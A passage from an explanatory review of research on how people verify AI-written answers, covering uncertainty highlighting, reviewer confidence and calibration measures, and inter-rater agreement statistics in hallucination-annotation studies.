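Accuracy and time did not differ significantly between the groups. The word marks significantly raised overall agreement, by about the same amount for wrong and right answers. Signal detection sensitivity, calculated from these averages, is about 1 with or without word marks, while the criterion rises from 0.5 to 0.7, so people became more willing to accept answers but no better at telling which ones were wrong.

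Agreement may have increased because shading a few words makes all the others look certain. The researchers suggest that word marks reassure people about the details of an answer. Some participants found the shading a useful guide to what needed checking, while others called it "visual noise". The study compared ten outcomes across three kinds of marks, so the increase could be due to chance, and the finding needs to be replicated.

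The marks on reasoning steps reduced checking. Link clicks fell from 55.7% to 31.8%, and web searches fell from 34.2% of questions to 24.7%. Twelve people who saw these marks said they had not verified the answers, compared with five who saw whole-answer marks and four who saw word marks. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram itself as a check. People who saw it still searched more when the AI was wrong (33.9% of questions) than when it was right (15.7%), so they may have chosen better which answers to check.

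The link figures are unclear because the paper gives different numbers for the same group. In the text, the reasoning-steps group's click rate is 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. Each person saw four answers of each kind, so the overall rate should be about 16%, not the reported 31.8%. A table in the paper gives 20.2% and 36.6% instead. The interval around another of the link figures extends to 103.3%, which is impossible for a share of questions.

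These numbers would make sense if the larger ones were average clicks per question and the smaller ones were the share of questions with at least one click. An average can exceed 100% because people can open several links for one question. The drop from 55.7 to 31.8 would then be in clicks per 100 questions, and the share of questions on which people opened a source would be much lower than either figure.

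Two other results are inconsistent. In the group without marks, participants agreed with wrong answers 51.7% of the time according to the text but 47.2% according to the table. Only 51.7% fits the overall agreement rate of 67.4%. Confidence in the AI's answers was lowest with reasoning-step marks in the planned analysis but highest with those marks in the exploratory analysis, so the study doesn't show how they affect trust in the AI.

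Poor uncertainty estimates could explain why none of the marks improved accuracy. The researchers deliberately did not correct the estimates or select answers whose estimates were good, because they wanted to test what current systems would show. But the whole-answer percentages contained useful information. The uncertainty was 87%, 75%, 55% and 42% for the four wrong answers, and 52%, 21% and 7% for three of the right ones. Someone who rejected every answer with an uncertainty above 50% would have been right on five of these seven (71%), while the people who saw the percentages were right 61.7% of the time. Seven answers are too few for a firm comparison, but people apparently could have made better use of the marks.

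One reason may be that participants didn't know what the percentages meant. Some complained that they couldn't tell how the system had calculated its certainty, or noticed that the percentage didn't always match the quality of the answer. Others used the numbers as a rough prompt to check further, including one who had to "really dig" when the uncertainty was around 50%.

### Choosing what to check

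Signs of uncertainty may be more useful when there is too much text to check in full. The system in *U-Lens* (2026) ranks the doubtful parts of a long AI answer, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it. It ranks them using a statistical model that estimates the chance that each word, sentence or passage is supported, based on signals such as token probabilities. The researchers chose and trained the model on 120 AI answers and tested it on another 30, which together provided 7,059 labelled examples.

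The 18 participants imagined they were preparing background material for a teammate. Each person reviewed one answer with U-Lens and another with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The comparison therefore shows what ranking and explanations add to basic labels, but not how either display compares with plain text. Participants had exactly five checks for each answer, which they could use for actions such as opening a Wikipedia page or asking another AI model.

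| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on sound claims, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements on the checked claims | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the final note to the teammate (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in correct judgements. But accuracy per check may understate the benefit of the ranking, because people probably identified more errors with U-Lens, although the researchers did not test this. With U-Lens, people made about 3.6 correct judgements in five checks, and at least 3.5 of these must have identified real errors, because almost none of the checks went to sound claims. With the labels, they made about 3.1 correct judgements in total, some of which may have been about sound claims.

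The published averages may leave out two of the 18 participants. Eighteen people making five checks each would give 90 judgements, but no whole number out of 90 comes to 62.5% or 72.5%. Both percentages are possible with 16 people, as are the averages of 1.75 and 0.13, but the paper mentions no exclusions. The labels may also favour the system, because the AI model GPT-5.4 both labelled the training examples and helped to identify the errors in the test answers. A researcher verified the errors in the test answers, but errors that GPT-5.4 tends to miss could be absent from both sets of labels.

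U-Lens directed participants' attention well to the text it marked, but drew it away from the rest. One participant said, "I did not read the unmarked content very carefully", and another said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". But a third, when not in a hurry, spent extra effort looking for problems in the unmarked text.

The study did not measure how many errors people missed in unmarked text. A future experiment could do so by including unsupported claims that the software fails to mark and reporting separately how often people detect them. A third group with plain text would show how many of those errors people catch without marks to follow.

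## Does reviewers' confidence match their accuracy?

Reviewers' confidence matches their accuracy only loosely. They tend to be a little surer of right verdicts than of wrong ones, but they make many errors with full confidence, and AI advice can make them both surer and less accurate. Low confidence is a good reason to check a verdict again, but a verdict shouldn't escape checking just because the reviewer was sure of it.

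### Three kinds of confidence

Suppose a chatbot states that it is 85% sure of an answer. A reviewer investigates, decides the answer has only a 10% chance of being right, and rejects it. The reviewer's confidence is then 10% in the answer and 90% in their own verdict. If asked "How confident are you?", the reviewer could give either figure, so researchers have to specify which one they mean.

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 560 people to read nine AI answers each. Participants rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5, then their confidence in that rating. One group saw only the answers, another also saw three Google results, and a third ran a search themselves.

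| Average rating (1 to 5) | Correct answers | Minor errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone: accuracy | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Answer alone: confidence | 3.91 | 3.53 | 3.74 |
| Supplied results: accuracy | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Supplied results: confidence | 4.09 | 3.57 | 3.68 |
| Own search: accuracy | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |
| Own search: confidence | 4.32 | 3.73 | 3.90 |

People rated answers with major errors as less accurate than answers with minor errors, and they were more confident in their ratings of answers with major errors. Searching for themselves also made people more confident. For major errors, they were significantly more confident than people with supplied results, although both groups gave these answers similar accuracy ratings. The study can't measure calibration, because an answer with a minor error has no single correct accuracy rating.

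*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the usual ways of estimating an AI's own confidence measure different things. It also reports that training GPT-4 on human feedback made its answer probabilities less well calibrated, possibly because such training tends to reward confident answers.

### Collecting confidence ratings

To tell whether reviewers are more confident when they are right, researchers need a confidence rating for every verdict. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) tested people on deepfake videos before and after feedback and found that they were overconfident on average. But it asked about confidence only once for each set of videos, after both rounds, so the ratings can't show whether feedback changed participants' confidence or whether they were surer of their errors than of their correct judgements.

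A five-point scale is easy to use, but a rating of 4 is not a probability. To compare it with accuracy, researchers have to decide what percentage each point stands for. A rating of 1 could mean 0%, or it could mean 50%, since a guess between two verdicts is right half the time. This choice can reverse the result, as the averages from the experiment by Irons and colleagues show:

| | Full article | AI explanation |
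|---|---|---|
| Average confidence rating | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Converted with 1 as 0% and 5 as 100% | 78% | 80% |
| Converted with 1 as 50% and 5 as 100% | 89% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 80.8% |

The full-article group was underconfident by about 8 points under the first conversion and overconfident by about 3 under the second. Under both conversions, confidence minus accuracy was 6 or 7 points higher in the explanation group, although the groups did not differ significantly in confidence or accuracy. Asking for confidence as a percentage, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty, avoids the conversion.

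### Four measures

The overconfidence gap is the simplest measure:

overconfidence gap = average stated confidence − share of verdicts that are right

A reviewer's average confidence can match their overall accuracy even when their confidence is far off on both easy and hard claims. For example, suppose a reviewer is 60% confident on easy claims and gets 90% right, then is 90% confident on the same number of hard claims and gets 60% right. Their confidence and accuracy both average 75%.

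Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this cancellation. Researchers group the verdicts by stated confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group. They then average these differences, ignoring their direction and giving more weight to groups with more verdicts.

The Brier score measures the error in each confidence rating:

Brier score = average of (stated confidence − result)²

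The Brier score is the average squared difference between a reviewer's stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25. Researchers can also use the Brier score to calculate bonuses because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reviewers get the best expected score by reporting their true confidence.

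The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 means confidence separates them no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it works with a five-point scale.

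Here are four invented reviewers who each judge 100 claims and get 60 right:

| Stated confidence | Gap | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 30 points | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 100% on 20 verdicts, all right; 50% on the other 80, half of them right | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 100% on the same 20; 90% on the other 80 | 32 points | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

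The first reviewer reports 90% confidence in each of 100 verdicts, 60 of which are right. Each right verdict has a squared error of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one has 0.9² = 0.81, so the Brier score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. The second reviewer, who is also right 60 times but always reports 60% confidence, scores 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. The second reviewer is perfectly calibrated, but the ratings don't show which 40 verdicts are wrong because they are all the same.

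The fourth reviewer has the same Brier score as the first but is more useful to a manager, because all 40 errors are among the verdicts rated 90%. A manager who knew this reviewer's record could read "90%" as 50%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) similarly points out that developers can often correct an AI system's poor calibration afterwards by rescaling its scores, but that improving its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones usually requires changing the model or its training. According to *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026), users will misinterpret a badly calibrated score but will learn nothing from one that can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

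Expected calibration error (ECE) is unreliable when each person gives only a few verdicts. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people were equally confident about real and deepfake videos, but correctly judged 79% of the real ones and 72% of the deepfakes. Their average ECE was 0.24 for real videos and 0.32 for deepfakes. The published totals imply that each person judged only two videos of each kind. With two verdicts, someone can be right 0%, 50% or 100% of the time, so even a perfectly calibrated person who is 80% sure of both would have an average ECE of about 0.26. The lower accuracy on deepfakes at the same confidence is better evidence of overconfidence about them than either ECE value.

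### What models know and what people think they know

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) compared people's confidence in AI answers with the models' own confidence. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions, with a model's answer and explanation for each, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They never saw the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

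| AUC | GPT-3.5, multiple choice | PaLM 2, multiple choice | GPT-4o, short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People's confidence in the answer | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities helped indicate which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of this information to people. People's confidence was also much less well calibrated than the models', and on the multiple-choice questions people were mainly overconfident. This was probably partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models were therefore right only 50–63% of the time, and participants may have expected higher accuracy.

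A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest version had no explanation, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with only the single sentence. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, as the average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentence.

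Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence, so that low-confidence answers included "I am not sure". They kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match. Calibration and AUC both improved, but people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not. People could recognise a doubtful answer without knowing the right one. When they overrode the AI, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the AI on the same questions. A reviewer with a source to consult might benefit more from knowing which answers were doubtful.

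### Wrong advice and higher confidence

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Only some participants had access to the model's answers.

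Only the second experiment, with 812 people, measured confidence. Participants rated it from 0 to 100 after each question. Half of them earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, no payment for accuracy | 28% | 10% |
| Confidence, no payment for accuracy | 29.6 | 75.9 |
| Correct answers, with payment | 33% | 17% |
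| Confidence, with payment | 37.7 | 73.5 |

If the ratings are read as percentages, people whose pay did not depend on accuracy were overconfident by about 2 points without AI and about 66 points with it. Paying people for accuracy led them to ask for advice less often and answer more accurately, but those with access to AI remained nearly as confident.

The size of the gap depends on the choice of questions. If the AI had been right three times out of four, a confidence of 76 would have roughly matched its accuracy. Participants had no feedback showing that this AI was unusually bad, and they may have relied on experience with better ones. The experiment therefore shows how people respond when an AI fails unexpectedly, but doesn't estimate how overconfident they are in everyday use. Participants also had no source to check, so reviewers who have one might do better.

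People can overestimate their performance even when AI improves it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI assistance raised scores by about 3 points, but people overestimated their scores by about 4. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) had people plan events such as a camping trip. In their second experiment, they randomly assigned 300 people to receive AI advice or not, and the advice raised participants' confidence in both the AI and themselves.

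Asking people about their confidence may change their answers. Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence in one of five experiments. In that experiment, participants who had no AI and were not paid for accuracy declined to answer 17% of the questions, compared with 32–44% in the other four. The researchers suspected that the confidence question encouraged guessing and removed it from later experiments. A study of checking could test for this by asking only half of its reviewers about confidence.

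### Choosing verdicts for a second look

If an organisation can afford to have a colleague recheck only some verdicts, the least confident ones are an obvious choice. How well this works depends on AUC. Suppose that 20% of verdicts are wrong and a colleague rechecks the least confident 20%. If confidence follows equally wide bell curves for right and wrong verdicts, the recheck covers this share of the errors:

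| AUC of reviewers' confidence | Share of errors among the rechecked verdicts |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (same as choosing at random) | 20% |
| 0.60 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 45% |
| 0.90 | 67% |

If reviewers' confidence had the AUC of about 0.6 that Steyvers and colleagues found, using it to choose which verdicts to recheck would be only slightly better than choosing at random. But Steyvers and colleagues measured people's confidence in the AI's answers when they had no evidence to check, so the AUC for reviewers' confidence in their own verdicts could be higher.

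Medicine has more direct evidence, though not about AI-written text. *What factors influence cellular pathologists' confidence in case reporting?* (Evans, Kimani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 16,187 diagnoses by 16 pathologists, who rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Of the 765 diagnoses with clinically important errors, 514 (67%) had the highest confidence rating. Only 35 diagnoses had a rating of 3 or less, and about 15 of those had an important error. That is about nine times the average error rate, so rechecking these 35 would have been efficient, but it would have covered only about 2% of the important errors.

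All 35 low ratings came from six of the 16 pathologists. A fixed cut-off therefore partly selects people willing to use the bottom of the scale. Rechecking each reviewer's least confident verdicts would avoid this, but it could waste effort on reviewers who rarely make mistakes.

Smaller studies also found many confident errors. In *Diagnostic performance of dual-phase photon-counting detector for localization of parathyroid adenomas*, three readers looked for small gland tumours on scans. When there was a tumour to find, they rated their confidence at 3 or less in 36% of all readings and 54% of misses, so nearly half of the misses came with higher confidence. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, average confidence ranged only from 6.1 to 7.2 out of 10 across seven cases, while accuracy ranged from 35% to 70%.

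Confidence is even less likely to reveal omissions, because reviewers can't feel unsure about an omission they haven't noticed. In their first experiment, Colombatto and colleagues removed one important step from the AI's event plans. The step appeared in 30% of the plans people wrote without advice and 15% of those they wrote after requesting the AI's advice. Neither people's confidence in themselves nor their confidence in the AI predicted whether they included the step, although the researchers caution that few plans included it.

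An organisation can instead use an AI checker's confidence to decide what people should review, as Jain and colleagues did. Their system beat the AI alone at a range of cut-offs, including the 62% they chose. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested an inexpensive AI judge called JEV on comparing answers and detecting hallucinations. JEV was right on 94.7% of the items marked as safe to accept based on its confidence score, and on 67.7% of those marked for a second judge. The AUC of its confidence was between 0.73 and 0.88, depending on the task.

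A confidence score that works on one task can fail on another. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested the model Jev on labelling tasks. On a task about empathy, Jev gave 78% of the items a confidence of at least 90%, but only 38.3% of those labels were right. An organisation should test a checker's confidence scores on its own material before using them to choose what to recheck.

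Disagreement between a reviewer and an AI checker may be a better guide to what needs rechecking than the reviewer's confidence. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of medical text, the first annotators found only about a fifth of the sections that later reviewers confirmed had errors. An AI judge found 71–80% of them, and about 90% of its flags were correct. These figures may favour the AI, because the later reviewers read both its comments and the annotators' and may have missed errors that neither had raised. Still, rechecking every section that the AI flagged and the annotator accepted would have found many errors that the annotators missed.

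A second look also corrects only some errors. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second reader made the final decision. When the first reader was a radiologist, the share of cancers missed fell from 15.7% after the first reading to 9.3% after the second. When the first reader was an AI, it fell from 16.4% to 14.8%.

An organisation that uses reviewers' confidence to choose which verdicts to recheck should therefore also recheck a random sample of the confident ones. If a colleague finds six errors in a sample of 200, the estimated error rate is 3%, or about 300 errors per 10,000 confident verdicts. The true rate could be higher, because the colleague may miss some errors too.

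## How much do reviewers agree, and what does agreement show?

Reviewers nearly always agree when they compare a short AI answer with a known correct one. They agree much less when they have to search long sources. In one pilot study, clinicians judging whether an AI's decisions were unacceptable agreed barely more often than they would by chance. Low agreement means some verdicts are wrong or the question has more than one reasonable answer. High agreement is harder to interpret because reviewers can make the same mistake, and are more likely to when they have all read the same AI advice.

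### Percentage agreement and chance

Percentage agreement is the share of claims on which two reviewers give the same verdict. It includes matches that happen by luck. If two people each flagged a random 6% of claims without reading anything, they would still agree on about 89% of them, because both would pass nearly everything. Most agreement statistics therefore subtract an estimate of chance agreement:

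corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. The statistics differ mainly in how they estimate chance, and the estimates can be far apart. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 claims:

| | Reviewer B passes | Reviewer B flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
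| Reviewer A passes | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Reviewer A flags | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 92 of the 100 claims.

Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each reviewer flags claims. Two reviewers who each pass 94% of claims at random would both pass 0.94 × 0.94 of them and both flag 0.06 × 0.06, for a total agreement of 0.887. With observed agreement of 0.920, kappa is (0.920 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887) = 0.29.

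Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more reviewers. Agreement on a claim is the share of reviewer pairs that match, so two flags and one pass give one matching pair out of three. Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement from all the reviewers' verdicts pooled together, and it also comes to 0.29 here. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* explains that Cohen's version allows each reviewer a separate flagging rate, while the pooled version assumes a common one. Cohen's kappa is therefore slightly higher when one reviewer is consistently stricter than the other.

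Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead of matches:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The two reviewers gave 200 verdicts, 12 of them flags. Two verdicts drawn at random from the 200 would differ 11.3% of the time, and the reviewers differed on 8% of claims, so alpha is 1 − 0.080 ÷ 0.113 = 0.29. Alpha can handle missing verdicts and different numbers of reviewers per claim. When the categories are ordered, it can also count "supported" against "contradicted" as a bigger disagreement than "supported" against "partly supported".

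Gwet's AC1 gives a completely different result for the same table. Its chance estimate, which *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* writes out for any number of reviewers, is:

chance agreement = sum over categories of [share × (1 − share)] ÷ (number of categories − 1)

When reviewers flag 6% of claims and pass 94%, the chance agreement used in Gwet's AC1 is 0.06 × 0.94 + 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113. Observed agreement is 0.920, so AC1 is (0.920 − 0.113) ÷ (1 − 0.113) = 0.91. Gwet reasons that reviewers guess on only some claims, and probably guess less often when nearly all their verdicts are the same.

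The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical ratings, such as a score from 0 to 100 for how well the source supports a claim. The ICC in the design effect groups verdicts by reviewer. To measure agreement, researchers group the ratings by claim instead:

ICC = variance between claims ÷ (variance between claims + variance between reviewers + leftover variance)

Suppose one reviewer scores three claims 60, 70 and 80, and another scores them 70, 80 and 90. The variance is 100 between claims and 50 between reviewers, and there is no other variance, so the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 100 ÷ 150 = 0.67. Another version of the ICC ignores consistent differences between reviewers and would give 1, so a paper should specify which version it used. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* specifies single raters drawn at random and absolute agreement, the version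 that gives 0.67 here.

| Verdicts collected | Statistic that fits |
|---|---|
| Two reviewers, each judging every claim | Cohen's kappa |
| Three or more reviewers, with the same number of verdicts per claim | Fleiss' kappa |
| Gaps, varying numbers of reviewers or ordered categories | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Nearly all verdicts the same | AC1, reported beside kappa or alpha |
| Numerical scores | Intraclass correlation |

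In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) consider Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha the most flexible of these measures for unordered categories. A study may need more than one statistic. *The skill qualification system for portal hypertension in Japan*, for example, uses AC1 for judges' pass-or-fail verdicts and an ICC for their percentage scores.

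### The dispute over rare errors

If the two reviewers had both passed 46 claims and both flagged 46, instead of 90 and 2, they would still have agreed on 92% of the claims, but kappa, alpha and AC1 would all be 0.84. Kappa and alpha are lower in the original table, at 0.29, only because the reviewers flagged so few claims. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls this "the Kappa paradox": when a disease is rare, two doctors can agree on almost every patient and still have a low kappa.

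Supporters of AC1 say that kappa overestimates chance agreement in such cases. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, which Gwet co-wrote, presents his objection that kappa's estimate of chance agreement can range from 0 to 1 when it should never exceed 0.5. In that study, four pairs of clinicians agreed on 88–100% of diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. Their kappas were 0.57, 0.60, 0.74 and 1.00, and their AC1 values were 0.76, 0.84, 0.82 and 1.00.

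The argument for kappa is that the rare verdicts are the ones that matter. In the table of 100 claims, at least one reviewer flagged ten, and both flagged only two of those. An editor deciding which claims to fix would get mostly different lists from the two reviewers. The kappa of 0.29 reflects this disagreement, while the AC1 of 0.91 largely reflects their agreement on the 90 claims that neither flagged.

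Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) report in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* that almost all experts consider percentage agreement flawed because it ignores agreement that occurs by chance. Experts disagree about whether the estimate of chance agreement should depend on the number of categories, how lopsided the verdicts are or how difficult the task is.

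Neither statistic stays constant when only the base rate changes. Take two reviewers who both catch 74% of unsupported claims and wrongly flag 9% of supported ones, the rates calculated earlier for people with the full article in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. If they make their mistakes independently, their agreement depends on the material:

| Share of claims that are unsupported | Percentage agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
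|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 77% | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 11% | 81% | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| 5% | 83% | 0.19 | 0.78 |

The reviewers are equally good in every row, yet kappa falls and AC1 rises as errors become rarer. So a value from a test set in which 30% of claims are wrong can't be used to predict the value for a company's ordinary documents.

Verbal labels can make this more confusing. Many papers use a scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.21–0.40 is "fair", 0.41–0.60 "moderate", 0.61–0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". On this scale, the two reviewers in the example have either "fair" or "almost perfect" agreement, depending on the statistic. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary, and they designed the scale for kappa. The radiology review describes it as inappropriate for AC1, but the study of portal hypertension uses it for AC1.

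The simplest solution is to publish the four counts, from which readers can calculate any of these statistics. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition*, a study of growth lines in children's teeth, reports both kappa and AC1 for comparison. Researchers can also report agreement separately for flags and passes, which explains the disagreement between kappa and AC1 better than either statistic does. In the example, the other reviewer agreed with 2 of the 6 flags (33%) and 90 of the 94 passes (96%).

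### Published values

Published agreement ranges from nearly perfect to nearly zero, largely because the studies asked reviewers to do different things.

*Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of AI answers to Arabic questions. For one set, two annotators compared answers from 17 models with verified answers and supporting evidence. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026), two people judged whether 300 short answers were factually correct. They started from a reference answer and could check other sources if it was not enough to decide.

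Other annotators compared text with longer material. In *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024) gave people a list of arguments for and against a position and asked whether an AI's answer had added or dropped any. In the VeriTrail study by Metropolitansky and Larson, five people checked claims against nine or ten news articles. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) built the TRIVIA+ test set for *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. Its source material averages 9,300 characters and can reach 94,000.

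The hardest judgements were medical. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed hospital cases in stages and had AI systems recommend tests, treatments and discharge. In a pilot, ten people with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 decisions.

| Study | Question for the annotators | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alansari and colleagues | Does the answer contain a hallucination, given a verified answer? | Cohen's kappa | 0.94–0.98 |
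| Valjakka and colleagues | Is the short answer factually correct? | Cohen's kappa | 0.81 |
| Chang and colleagues | Did the AI drop an argument on the list? | Alpha | 0.73 |
| Chang and colleagues | Did the AI add an argument? | Alpha | 0.60 |
| Metropolitansky and Larson | Do the news articles support the claim? | Alpha | 0.49 |
| Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues | Does the source support the answer? | Fleiss' kappa | 0.46 |
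| Chen, Jiang and colleagues, pilot | Does the decision contain an error? | Fleiss' kappa | 0.28 |
| Chen, Jiang and colleagues, pilot | Is the decision unacceptable? | Fleiss' kappa | 0.04 |

Giving reviewers a verified answer removes most of the searching and much of the judgement from their task. One question in the Arabic material asked when the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, and a model answered "In the year 1945". The verified answer was that he graduated from the University of Damascus, in 1945. A reviewer who has the verified answer can see that the question names the wrong university, but one who searches only for the date might find 1945 and accept the model's answer.

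Agreement also falls when the same annotators make finer distinctions. In the second Arabic set, kappa was 0.92 on whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 on the broad type of error and 0.80 on the exact type. In the main study by Chen, Jiang and colleagues, alpha was 0.63 on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable, 0.28 on the clinical validity of each decision and 0.23 on its potential harm. These comparisons are better evidence of how the question affects agreement than comparisons between studies, because the annotators and the material stayed the same.

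Kappa also depends on how many of the answers contain hallucinations. For a given level of agreement, it is generally highest when about half do. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, about 45% did, and at that rate a kappa of 0.81 corresponds to about 90% agreement. If the annotators had labelled only 5% of answers as hallucinated, 90% agreement would have given a kappa of about zero.

The clinical pilot included only decisions that an AI judge had already identified as errors. Agreement was probably lower than it would be on a random sample, which would include obviously sound decisions that everyone could easily agree on. The AI judge's selections were also open to dispute, since clinicians in the main study confirmed an error in only 84 of 150 such cases. The value of 0.04 therefore shows that clinicians disagreed about suspected errors, but not that they would disagree about AI decisions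 in general.

### Borderline categories in FaithBench

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tried to deal with disagreement by giving annotators categories for borderline cases. Eleven people, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled summaries by ten AI models. They could call a passage "unwanted" if it was clearly a harmful hallucination, "benign" if it was unsupported but acceptable to a reader, or "questionable" if people might reasonably disagree. Each summary received the worst label given to any passage in it.

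Alpha was 0.75 for the two clear categories, consistent and unwanted summaries. It was 0.68 when the researchers counted benign summaries as consistent, and 0.58 when they also included "questionable" as a separate category. Annotators often disagreed about which cases were borderline.

These values also depend on discussion. Annotators first worked alone, and alpha in that round was sometimes as low as 0. They then discussed their disagreements, which raised alpha considerably, although the researchers encouraged people to keep verdicts they were confident in. Discussion can correct oversights, but it can also lead people to adopt a persuasive colleague's verdict. Agreement after discussion doesn't show how much reviewers working alone would agree, so a study should also report the first-round value.

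The summaries were unusually hard, because the researchers selected ones on which automatic detectors disagreed. Agreement on ordinary summaries would probably be higher.

### Four causes of disagreement

A low kappa can come from careless reviewers, vague guidelines, missing evidence or ambiguous claims. Each cause needs a different remedy, so it helps to identify the cause before hiring more reviewers.

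Careless reviewers disagree with themselves as well as with other people. Researchers can test for this by showing the same person a few claims twice, days apart. The study of white blood cell scans similarly compared doctors' first and second readings. Researchers can also look for people who often disagree with everyone else. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues did this with a statistical method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which estimates the right labels and each annotator's reliability together. They removed several low-scoring annotators once about a third of the data was labelled. This method can also lead researchers to remove a careful person who interprets the instructions differently from the majority.

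Vague guidelines cause disagreements that cluster around one type of claim. For example, if the guidelines don't specify whether to check support or truth, reviewers will disagree about true details that are missing from the reference. Valjakka and colleagues tested this distinction by changing AI judges' instructions from "supported by the reference" to "factually correct". Agreement with the human labels on factual correctness improved for most combinations of judge and answering model. The models and answers stayed the same, so the criterion must have caused some of the disagreement.

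A rule can settle many of these cases, even if it seems arbitrary. Under the TRIVIA+ guidelines, annotators could look up general terms and concepts, but not facts about specific people, dates or events. In one example, an answer calls Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar, but the article gives only his surname and his comments on a new film. Annotators had to mark the sentence "Not Mentioned", although a quick search would have confirmed his job. Without the rule, two careful people could easily give different verdicts.

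Reviewers can disagree because evidence is missing, either because they search different places or because they receive incomplete sources. In the study by Metropolitansky and Larson, 13% of claims needed articles beyond the nine or ten that the hired annotators had. The FaithBench team found in a pilot that some source passages contradicted themselves and that sports reports used terms the annotators did not know. To test whether missing evidence is the cause, researchers can give everyone the same relevant passages, as Niwa and colleagues did when they had people relabel claims. If the disagreement disappears, the reviewers read the evidence the same way but had not all found it.

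Some disagreement will remain even if all reviewers are careful, understand the rules and have the same evidence. Chang and colleagues describe an AI answer that changed "consensus" to "unanimity". Reviewers can reasonably differ over whether this is a new claim or a loose paraphrase. Clinicians also differed over which omitted tests counted as errors, how long a test could wait and where moderate harm became severe.

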